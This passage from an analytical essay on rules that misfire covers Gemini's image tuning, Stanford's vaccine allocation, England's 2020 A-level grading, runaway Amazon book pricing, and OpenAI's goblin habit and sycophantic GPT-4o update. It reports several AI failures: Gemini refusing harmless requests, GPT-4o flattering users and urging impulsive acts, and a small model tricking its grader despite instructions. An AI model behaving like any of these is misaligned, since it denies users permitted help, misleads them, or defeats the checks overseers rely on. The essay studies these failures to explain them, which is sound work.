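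Judith Wagner DeCew, who reviewed Schauer's book, explains that he does not consider a rule defective just because it is over- or under-inclusive. Such a misfit raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

### Gemini's historical scenes

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, and within three weeks it had to stop the generator from drawing people. Raghavan (2024) gives the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The system was mainly meant to produce the picture a user asked for. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

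That reasoning holds when a request leaves open who should be in the picture. The tuning lacked an exception for requests that specify this, either directly ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or through a historical or cultural setting. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that the generator produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. An ordinary person could see that these images were wrong, and they didn't help users who wanted to see people like themselves in everyday scenes.

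Gemini also refused some harmless requests. Raghavan treats this as a separate fault and says the model had become far more cautious than Google intended. An exception for historical scenes would not have fixed these refusals.

As an immediate fix, Google stopped generating any images of people, including the footballers and dog walkers for whom the rule had worked. It promised to test extensively before turning the feature back on.

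Raghavan does not give the wording of any instruction or describe how the tuning worked, so outsiders cannot confirm that the system followed its rule exactly. But the explanation fits the pictures well, since a rule that varied the people in every scene would produce this kind of error.

### Stanford's first 5,000 doses

Stanford Medicine, a Californian hospital system, received its first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020 and used an algorithm to choose the first 5,000 staff to get them. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) reports that only seven of the 5,000 doses went to front-line residents and fellows. Stanford had about 1,300 of these trainee doctors, and many of them treated Covid-19 patients.

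The main goal was presumably to protect the staff whose work put them most at risk. According to a chief resident's email cited in ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), residents were at a disadvantage because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation.

Age and location are both reasonable proxies in typical cases. Older people are more likely to become seriously ill with Covid-19, and a nurse's ward is a good guide to how many infected patients that nurse meets. Age is the clearer example of a secondary rule, because it serves an aim besides protecting the most exposed. Location was closer to the main goal, but the rule needed an exception for staff who treat patients without a fixed place of work, such as residents, who usually move between departments.

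The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders that the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March. In the letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2020), they said the leaders were blaming an error in an algorithm "meant to ensure equity and justice". A lottery would have given the residents many more doses. Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* puts the workforce at more than 35,000. If 5,000 doses had gone to 35,000 people at random, the 1,300 residents would have received about 185.

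"Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," a Stanford director told protesters, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). As with Walmart.com's "mapping", the software may still have followed its rule. If the email was right, the formula gave young people without a location low scores, and the software ranked them accordingly. But if the designers assumed that everybody had a location, they never specified how a blank should affect the score, and the software had no rule to follow in that case.

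Stanford apologised and changed the method within a week. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that the new method put more weight on exposure to Covid-19 in clinical settings. Changing the weighting was probably better than adding an exception for residents, because it could also help other staff who move between wards.

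### A-level grades without exams

In March 2020, England cancelled its summer exams, including A levels, which pupils usually take at eighteen and universities use to select students. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the exam regulator Ofqual, describes what replaced them. The main goal was to give each pupil the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam. For each subject, teachers estimated every pupil's grade and ranked the pupils.

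The estimates would have raised the share of grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. The government had directed Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual also wanted a grade to represent the same standard at every school, and some schools had estimated more generously than others. It therefore added a secondary rule that tied each school's grades to its past results.

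For A levels, the calculation began with the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier pupils in their GCSEs, the exams taken at sixteen. For each grade, the formula was

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or higher. The national relationship between GCSE and A-level results predicts a share *q* for this year's pupils and *p* for the past ones. The share of pupils with GCSE records is *r*, taken from this year or the past years, whichever is lower, so the adjustment counts for less when few pupils have records. The resulting *P* is the share of this year's pupils who should get that grade or higher. The exam boards then gave out the grades in the order that teachers had ranked the pupils. They used the teachers' estimated grades only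 in small classes.

Suppose a school has a class of ten pupils this year and entered 30 pupils over the previous three years. The two groups have equally good GCSE results, but this year's class happens to have no weak pupils.

| Grade | Past pupils (30) | Grades available this year (10) | Teachers' estimates (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 0 |
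| E | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fail | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two of 30 past pupils failed, which is equivalent to two-thirds of a fail among ten pupils and rounds to one. The pupil ranked tenth therefore fails, although the teachers expected a C. Better work would not have removed the fail, because if the tenth pupil had overtaken the ninth, the ninth would have failed instead.

This grade was provisional. Ofqual next placed all pupils on a national scale, where a pass initially began at 100 marks, and moved the boundaries to fit the expected national results. Ofqual's formula gives the tenth pupil 75 marks, so the pupil passes only if the national pass boundary falls to 75 or lower. Stronger GCSE results across the class could also have prevented the fail, since the predicted pass rate needed to rise by less than two percentage points. Neither the national boundary nor the class's GCSE results depend on what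 the pupil did in the A-level course.

Ofqual's worked example describes a class of 35 at a school where four of 89 past pupils had failed. The class had better GCSE results than past pupils, which raised the predicted pass rate from 95.5 to 96.9 percent, but the pupil ranked last still got a provisional fail.

Someone who saw only the certificate could not tell that the grade was wrong. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, published that December, notes that surprising results are common even in normal years. It reproduces a study of about 61,000 A-level results, 8.8 percent of which were at least two grades away from the teachers' estimates. Of the 612 results that teachers had expected to be fails, 40 percent were passes. So some of the surprising grades in 2020 may have been what the pupils would have got in exams. But most people would call it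 a mistake to fail a pupil because two earlier pupils had failed.

The exam boards issued A-level results on 13 August. Ofqual's *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) dates the decision to use teachers' grades to 17 August. Pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. This removed the forced fails but also gave up the secondary rule. According to Ofqual, results at grade A based on the teachers' estimates alone were 12.5 percentage points higher than in 2019.

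### Unforeseen or accepted

A rule can fit a case badly because nobody thought of the case, or because somebody did and accepted the poor fit to keep the rule simple. Lawmakers who set a driving age know that it will exclude some responsible fifteen-year-olds. Schauer uses the term "open texture" for the opposite extreme, where even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can go wrong in circumstances "neither imagined nor imaginable" when it was written.

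The A-level pupils whom the grading rule did not fit are comparable to the people whom a minimum driving age does not fit. Ofqual had worried throughout about pupils who were unusual for their school, and it decided to release the grades and correct the unreliable ones on appeal.

Google and Stanford seem not to have foreseen their cases, though Vikings and young doctors are easy to imagine. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted inaccurate historical images, and Stanford's leaders called the allocation an error. True open texture, where a rule meets a case its makers could not have imagined, is probably rarer than developers would like to think. A better example would be a shop that adopted the slow-seller rule in 2019 and ended up promoting suitcases in spring 2020, when hardly anyone could travel.

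One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the developer would have changed the rule if shown the result before release. If so, they had not foreseen the case, and the remedy is to look harder for such cases. If they would have kept the rule anyway, they had accepted such results, so more testing will not help, and the dispute is about whether the rule's simplicity justifies them.

The harm from such a rule depends on how many cases it gets wrong, how serious each mistake is, and whether anyone can undo it in time. A responsible fifteen-year-old has to wait a year to drive, but a pupil with the wrong A-level grade could lose a university place. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, notes that decisions about young people's lives depended on the grades on the day they came out. An appeal that took weeks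 might have corrected the grade too late to save the place.

People can also foresee a case but misjudge how others will react to it. The review found that when regulators checked whether the public would accept the system, they focused on the method rather than its effect on individuals. Ofqual concluded afterwards that people would not accept even one-grade differences from the teachers' estimates. Such differences are routine in other years, but these pupils had sat no exam and so had no chance to show what they could do.

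### Listing the exceptions in advance

If a rule gives wrong results in certain cases, the developer can sometimes fix it by listing those cases as exceptions. The umbrella shop could exempt discontinued products from promotion, provided its catalogue records which ones are discontinued.

Before it released any grades, Ofqual wrote several exceptions, including one for private candidates, who take an exam through a school that has not taught them. Schools might have ranked these candidates low to protect their own pupils, so Ofqual graded those pupils first and then fitted the private candidates in between. But at a distance-learning provider every pupil is a private candidate, so there was nobody to fit them between, and Ofqual had to make a further exception.

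This is a general problem, because an exception is itself a rule about a class of cases and can also be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. Suppose Google had told Gemini to vary people except in historical scenes. The exception would wrongly cover an ancient port whose traders came from many places, and it would miss a present-day ceremony whose participants all come from one community. Raghavan's list adds cultural settings, but somebody still has to decide whether a knight in a fantasy game counts as historical.

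Ofqual's exception for small classes shows the harm such choices can do. Past results are a poor guide when there are few pupils, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades a weight that depended on the harmonic mean of two numbers, the pupils this year and the pupils in the past data. When the mean was below 5, only the teachers' grades counted. Above that, their weight fell steadily, reaching zero at 15. In the example above, the mean is 2 / (1/10 + 1/30) = 15, so the class of ten just misses the exception. With five pupils this year and 15 in the past data, the mean would be 7.5, and the teachers' grades would get three-quarters of the weight.

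In 2019, about 18.5 percent of A-level entries came from groups with a mean size of 15 or less. Teachers' grades tended to be generous, so the exception gave many pupils in small classes an advantage over those in large ones, although the secondary rule was meant to make grades fair between schools. Ofqual knew this but thought it would be worse to offset the generosity by marking down the large classes.

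Even a simple exception can be hard to apply. Many people feared that the grade calculation would mark down a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results. Before results day, Ofqual tried to identify such pupils among 738,418 A-level entries. One method looked for pupils whose GCSE results were more than two standard deviations above their class average. The other applied the same threshold to teachers' grades. Both methods kept only pupils who were ranked first or second and whose calculated grade differed from their teachers' grade.

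The GCSE method picked out 2,485 entries and the method based on teachers' grades picked out 2,272, but only 701 were on both lists. The GCSE method skipped 125,577 entries because it could not match the pupils to suitable GCSE records. Outstanding GCSE results were also an unreliable sign that the calculation had treated a pupil badly. Before Ofqual applied the other conditions, about 64 percent of the entries the GCSE method picked out already had the grade their teachers expected, compared with 59 percent of all entries.

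Inspecting individual cases did not always show whether a grade was wrong. One pupil whose teachers expected an A* got a calculated B at a school whose other estimates were only slightly generous, which looked like a mistake. Another went from A* to C at a school that had overestimated by more than a grade on average. Ofqual thought some reduction was right but could not tell how much. A brilliant pupil and an overrated one can have the same GCSE results, rank and teachers' grade, so no list based on these can separate them. Ofqual called its thresholds "largely arbitrary", abandoned the lists and left the cases to appeals, where people could consider other evidence.

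An exception therefore often needs its own proxy, which can also fail. An exception for out-of-season goods would remove the sun cream from the umbrella page in October. But the shop would need to record each product's season, and the exception would also hide sun cream from customers preparing for a skiing holiday.

Lists of exceptions also grow quickly because each combination of facts may need its own exception. Ten yes-or-no facts about a product (seasonal, discontinued, on sale and so on) have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Most combinations will never matter, but the developer has to consider them to find the ones that will. Exceptions are most worth writing for cases that are common or costly and that the system can recognise from data it already has.

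### Trying extreme and rare cases

Before releasing a rule, a developer can try it on unusual cases. For the umbrella shop, this means running an October search with October sales figures. A tester at Stanford could have entered a 28-year-old doctor with a blank location, or counted how many doses each group of staff would get. A class of ten with no weak pupils would have exposed the problem in the A-level calculation. These tests take little work, and anyone who knows what the system is for can see at once that the results are wrong.

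Average accuracy is much less useful for finding such cases. When Ofqual tested its method on 2019 data, more than 90 percent of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. For this figure, Ofqual left out classes of fewer than ten and assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly. Nearly one prediction in ten could still have been wrong by two or more grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had checked their results mostly in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades before results day. It thought that the concerns about grades far from teachers' estimates were predictable and that quality checks should include such cases.

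Random checks of individual outputs also miss rare failures. If a rule gives an absurd result once in 10,000 uses, a tester who checks 1,000 random outputs has less than a 10 percent chance of finding one. The tester would have to check about 30,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance. At a million uses a day, the rule would produce about 100 absurd results each day.

A more efficient method is to run the system with and without the secondary rule and inspect the outputs that change most. In the shop, sun cream would jump from last place to first, so that search would be among the first the tester inspected. Google could have compared pictures from the same requests before and after its tuning. This method can find cases that nobody imagined, as long as they are among the inputs tested.

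Comparing the two sets of grades works less well when nobody knows the right answer. Ofqual describes a school where teachers expected every biology pupil to get an A or A*, although fewer than half had done so in the previous three years. The comparison would flag this school, but the statistics could not show whether the teaching had improved greatly or the teachers were far too optimistic. The comparison would also rank the brilliant pupil at a weak school low on the list, because that pupil might lose only one grade.

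After the Gemini episode, Google's chief executive promised staff better launch procedures, with "robust evals and red-teaming", according to NPR (2024). In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, so they can find odd cases that a random sample would miss. The results still depend on what the testers think of, and a public launch brings in far more people with more varied requests. Raghavan would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing pictures, but he did promise that Google would act when it found a problem.

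Tests also go out of date. In July the umbrella shop's slow sellers might be gloves and scarves, and a developer who tested the rule then would not have seen sun cream near the top of an umbrella search. The shop would have to repeat the test as the seasons change.

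## Small rules applied again and again

A single test search for an umbrella in October would have revealed the sun cream mistake. Other rules give sensible results when applied once, but produce absurd ones after many rounds, each starting from the previous result.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic. Eisen recalls in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, starting at $1,730,045.91.

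Eisen first thought this was a joke. But both sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were large and well rated, and the next day both prices had gone up. Eisen kept watching and found the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin, asking $9.98 if its rival asked $10. Bordeebook's rule is stranger, since it guaranteed that its copy would cost more. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book. It had far more good ratings than most sellers, and some buyers will pay extra for a seller they trust. If one of them ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so its price had to cover that cost and leave a profit.

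### When two pricing rules run away

Let *q* be bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Profnath changes its price to 0.9983*q*, and bordeebook then changes its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983*q*, or about 1.2684*q*. Both prices therefore rise by about 26.8 percent a round. After *n* rounds, bordeebook's price is

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ × 1.2684ⁿ

At one round a day, the price doubles about every three days. A book that starts at $100 costs about $23.4 million after 52 rounds, less than eight weeks later.

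The prices Eisen recorded fit this closely. Two rounds after $1,730,045.91, profnath's price should be about $2.78 million, and bordeebook's next price should be $3,536,674, which is within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 Eisen saw. After eight more rounds, the calculated price is within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, reached on 18 April.

If two sellers price this way, with multipliers *a* and *b*, each round multiplies the price by *ab*. The price rises without limit if *ab* is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and falls towards zero if it is below 1. Because profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17 percent, any markup above about 0.17 percent would have been enough to make the price keep rising. For the price to fall despite bordeebook's actual markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 percent.

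Two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17 percent would halve the price in about 204 rounds. Repricing software therefore needs a minimum price, the safeguard that failed at RepricerExpress. Eisen expects even more bizarre results with more than two sellers. If three sellers each base their price on the next seller's in a circle, the same condition applies to the product of all three multipliers.

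Even a loop that levels off can produce an absurd result. Suppose bordeebook had added a fixed $27 to profnath's price instead of 27 percent. The price would then climb more and more slowly and level off at about $15,900, where *q* = 0.9983*q* + 27. Starting from $100, it would reach about $1,440 after 52 rounds, which is far below $23.4 million but still much too high for this book.

### A price ceiling

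Eisen points out that neither seller's software had a "sanity check" on the prices it produced. The simplest check is a ceiling. Suppose profnath never asks more than $200, so its new price is 0.9983*q* or $200, whichever is lower. If it starts at $100, its price rises to $126.84, then $160.89, and then $200 instead of $204.08. Bordeebook's price then rises to $254.12, and neither price changes again, even though bordeebook has no ceiling of its own.

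The price still rises until it reaches the ceiling, so profnath has to pick a figure that somebody might pay. Another solution is to tie one of the prices to something outside the loop. If profnath had asked twice the price of the cheapest used copy, or $71.08, bordeebook would have asked $90.31, and neither price would have moved until the used copy's price did.

Correcting the price without changing the rules is not enough. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, 1.270589 times as much. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up to $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers do not produce that figure from $106.23, so one of the sellers may have changed a setting. The price was still rising, however.

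The book's pricing is a proxy-rule failure if we take each seller's main goal to be selling books at a profit. Both programs followed their secondary rules exactly, the price was obviously wrong, and an unsellable copy served neither seller's goal. It is also a Goodhart failure, of the kind in which using a proxy changes what it indicates. A rival's price is a fair guide to a book's value if the rival doesn't base it on yours. Once each seller based its price on the other's, neither price reflected what a buyer would pay.

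### Where the goblins were

The overuse of "goblin" by OpenAI's models also began small. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company was not especially alarmed, since a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

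A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found where mentions of the creatures were concentrated. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with that personality as without it.

In the system prompt for this personality, OpenAI asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The company says this partly explains the quirkiness. But the parts of the prompt that the company has published don't mention creatures, and the goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so staff suspected the training.

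They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score outputs with either word higher. This figure does not show how large the advantage was, and nearly a quarter of the datasets showed none.

### The training loop

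OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that the model generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

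*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a result that explains the first three steps. It considers training that maximises a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards.

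The odds of a goblin are the number of answers that mention goblins for each answer that does not. Training multiplies these odds by a ratio, which is the average of *e*^(β*r*) among answers that mention goblins divided by the average among answers that do not. Goblins become more common whenever this ratio is above 1, even if the developers never thought about them. The reward cannot create a habit from nothing, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so the model must already have mentioned goblins occasionally.

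If developers resume training the model with the same reward, they multiply the odds again, just as each repricing multiplied the price of the book. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round raises the odds by 26.8 percent, the book's growth rate. The share of answers that mention a goblin reaches about 1 percent after ten rounds, 10 percent after 20 and 56 percent after 30. Unlike a price, this share has a ceiling, at which every answer mentions a goblin. The growth rate is only illustrative, and it would not stay constant in real training.

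The preference behind such a change may be slight. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a similar pattern, chatbots' overuse of words such as "nuanced". They had versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training on human preferences continue thousands of scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the earlier version to 51.4 in the later one. They then showed people pairs of abstracts, one with many of the words that had become more common and one with few. Readers preferred the abstract with more of these words by only 52.4 to 47.6 percent, even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed strongly in their use of them.

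This makes it plausible that a weak preference among raters produced the large increase, but doesn't prove it. The two versions of Llama also differed in other parts of their training, and some words on the list, such as "radar", rose steeply in frequency although it is hard to see why raters would prefer them.

The last two steps need no reward, because fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate whatever is in the examples. A small share of the examples can have a large effect. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) investigates why language models write so many stories about lighthouse keepers called Elias. The open model OLMo 3 saw 78,958 stories in the later stages of its training. Fewer than 4 percent of them contained any of 11 unusual words typical of these tales, but those stories strongly influenced what the model wrote.

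A model trained on its own answers may not always exaggerate its habits. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's existing biases, under certain assumptions about how the model learns. But the paper also describes models fine-tuned on natural language, in which some changes do not go steadily in one direction.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

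OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they tripled from 1 percent to 3 percent of Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent of other answers.

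This kind of spreading is possible because the same model, with the same internal numbers, produces the answers for every personality, so a change that training makes for one can alter the others. This does not always happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when it does. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, always under the same system prompt, and then tested the models under other prompts.

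The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly limited to the training prompt when that was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Goblins were about 62 percentage points more common under that line than under other prompts. Across four habits, including goblins and flattery, a habit tended to spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt was closer to its state with no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt, and that a habit spreads when training changes this default.

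Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues may explain why mentions of goblins spread in OpenAI's models. They first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so under a particular personality. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three personalities.

| Training | With the personality | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
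| Personality only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| No system prompt, then personality | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Training under the personality produced almost no mentions of goblins outside it. But when a model already had the habit by default, the same training raised mentions outside the personality from 46.4 to 68 percent. OpenAI's training loop could have created the same conditions. If rollouts with goblins got into its general fine-tuning data, the model would have picked up the habit by default, and any further reward under the Nerdy prompt would have strengthened it everywhere.

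The earlier training had this effect even when it taught a different habit. A model first trained on goblins with no system prompt, then trained to flatter users under a personality prompt, was more likely to flatter them under other prompts too.

These models learned about goblins by imitation and are far smaller than OpenAI's, which were trained with a reward. But Zhao and colleagues also found that a habit can spread when a model learns it from rewards. They trained a small model on programming problems, using a grader it could trick to assign the rewards. The model tricked the grader in 49.8 percent of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that told it not to.

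### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of both.

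Profnath corrected the price but left the rules in place, so the price climbed again. Removing the reward has the opposite limitation, because it stops the habit from growing but leaves it at its current level. The developer also has to deal with the examples of the habit that remain in the training data.

Filtering by word is an imperfect way of doing this, because a creature word is a proxy for a tic and some answers need the word. OpenAI searched the data and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter on "pigeon" that ignored context would also remove a sensible answer about birds nesting on a roof.

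For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI used a quicker fix and told the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Willison (2026) quoted this instruction on 28 April, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that it appears twice in the model's instructions. Gizmodo also describes chat logs in which a GPT-5.5 agent seemed to use "goblin" much as people use "thingy".

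The instruction is itself a secondary rule and can misfire as other rules do. It is meant to stop pointless whimsy, but it covers all animals. A programmer who asks for a cheerful name for a new tool might have liked "Otter", but an otter is not unambiguously relevant to the request. The instruction also doesn't cover new tics that don't involve creatures, such as calling every bug a wizard. The exception for relevant creatures greatly limits the damage, since somebody programming a game about trolls can still get help.

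The instruction also leaves the habit in the model and relies on the model to obey. OpenAI claims only that the instruction mitigates the problem, and has published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the creatures back. In the programming experiment, an instruction did little against a habit learned from a reward, although that model was much smaller than GPT-5.5.

Zhao and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training for any change in how the model answers when it has no system prompt. In one of the small models that had learned to mention goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 percent. In the programming experiment, a version of the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt in the main comparison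 and kept most of the improvement in correct solutions. A developer can use this method without knowing which habit to look for, so it would have helped OpenAI, which did not expect its model to mention goblins.

### The update that flattered everyone

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had a more serious problem with a secondary reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

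OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This is a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

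The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the model's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An added reward can do this without altering the original one. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the training score is the primary reward plus λ times the predicted user rating. An honest answer gets a primary reward of 0.8 and a predicted rating of 0.5, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5. The calculation is the same as for the umbrellas and the sun cream, but the effect lasts longer. A ranking weight reorders one page at a time, and the developer can undo it by setting the weight back to zero. In training, each comparison changes the model a little, and the accumulated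 changes affect all its later answers.

Shapira and colleagues developed their theorem to explain flattery of this kind. When training pushes only gently towards higher rewards, a model agrees with false beliefs more often if its existing agreeable answers earn a higher average reward than its existing corrections. When training pushes hard, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest, even if corrections earn more on average. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. As a remedy, they derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic.

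Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The test with users was unlikely to catch the problem. According to OpenAI, such tests rely on measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a reward teaches a model to win users' approval, the model will score better on a test that measures approval. The testers who felt uneasy were using a different standard, so their opinion was more valuable than one would expect from so few people.

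*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One flattering reply is pleasant and probably deserves its thumbs-up, but a person who hears for weeks that every plan is brilliant may make a bad decision, and ratings of individual replies won't record that decision.

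By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The goblins were harder to remove because they had accumulated over several models and were in the training data of the next one, so no recent version was free of them.

### Whether a learned habit counts

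Both cases fit the definition of a proxy-rule failure less neatly than the sun cream case does. The shop's developer told the software to raise slow sellers, and it did. OpenAI specified a reward, and training led its models to mention goblins or flatter people, though nobody at the company had told them to.

Whether this counts as following a rule depends on which system we mean. The training program followed a rule, which was to make answers more likely if the reward scored them highly. It carried this out exactly, just as it did for the boat that went in circles. The finished model is not following a rule when it mentions a goblin, because no reward is involved by the time a user asks a question.

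OpenAI chose the reward as a proxy for its purpose, which was to make playful answers more likely. Someone could call that purpose the real rule and object that the reward broke it by favouring goblins. But if every gap between a reward and its purpose counted as a malfunction, no reward could ever be followed exactly and still fail.

The spread of goblins to other personalities is harder to classify. The reward applied to Nerdy answers, where a goblin is not plainly wrong because the user chose a playful style. A goblin can be plainly wrong in a programming answer, but the reward was never meant to apply there. The programming answer still seems to count as a proxy-rule failure, because the specification determined which answers the training program scored but did not limit which other answers could change as a result. The goblin in that answer resulted from carrying out the specification,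 and it did nothing for users who wanted a nerdy companion.

An answer counts as a proxy-rule failure only if an ordinary person would call it a mistake. OpenAI admits that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A programmer who sees "goblin" several times a day in place of a software component's name has more reason to call it a mistake.

The flattering update is a clearer example of a secondary rule than the goblins are, because OpenAI describes the user ratings as an addition to a primary reward. It is a weaker case on the other conditions. Many of the flattering answers were not plainly wrong, since test users liked them and even expert testers noticed only that something felt off. The harm was slow and hard to see in any one reply. An answer that urged an angry person to do something reckless would qualify, because any reader could see the mistake.

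OpenAI has also not shown that the user ratings were the cause, and says several changes may each have contributed. A developer can test a ranking rule by removing it and running the search again, which takes seconds. The equivalent test for a trained model is to repeat the training without the added reward and compare the two models. OpenAI's account does not report such a comparison for either the flattery or the goblins.

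## Language models given a commercial rule

OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins from a reward used only during training. A developer can also give a language model a secondary rule by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which is part of the input for every answer.

Suppose the umbrella shop opens a chatbot and tells it to "try to recommend products that sell slowly". In a ranking score, λ sets how much relevance the rule can sacrifice. The chatbot's instruction has no λ, so the size of that sacrifice depends on the model's training. The recommender had only a relevance score of 0.05 and a sales figure for sun cream, but almost any language model, if asked, would answer that sun cream is no use in the rain.

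That knowledge probably makes absurd results rarer, but experiments published in 2026 show that models still produce some. The experiments also show models steering customers towards worse choices in ways that don't look absurd.

### Sponsored flights to Mumbai

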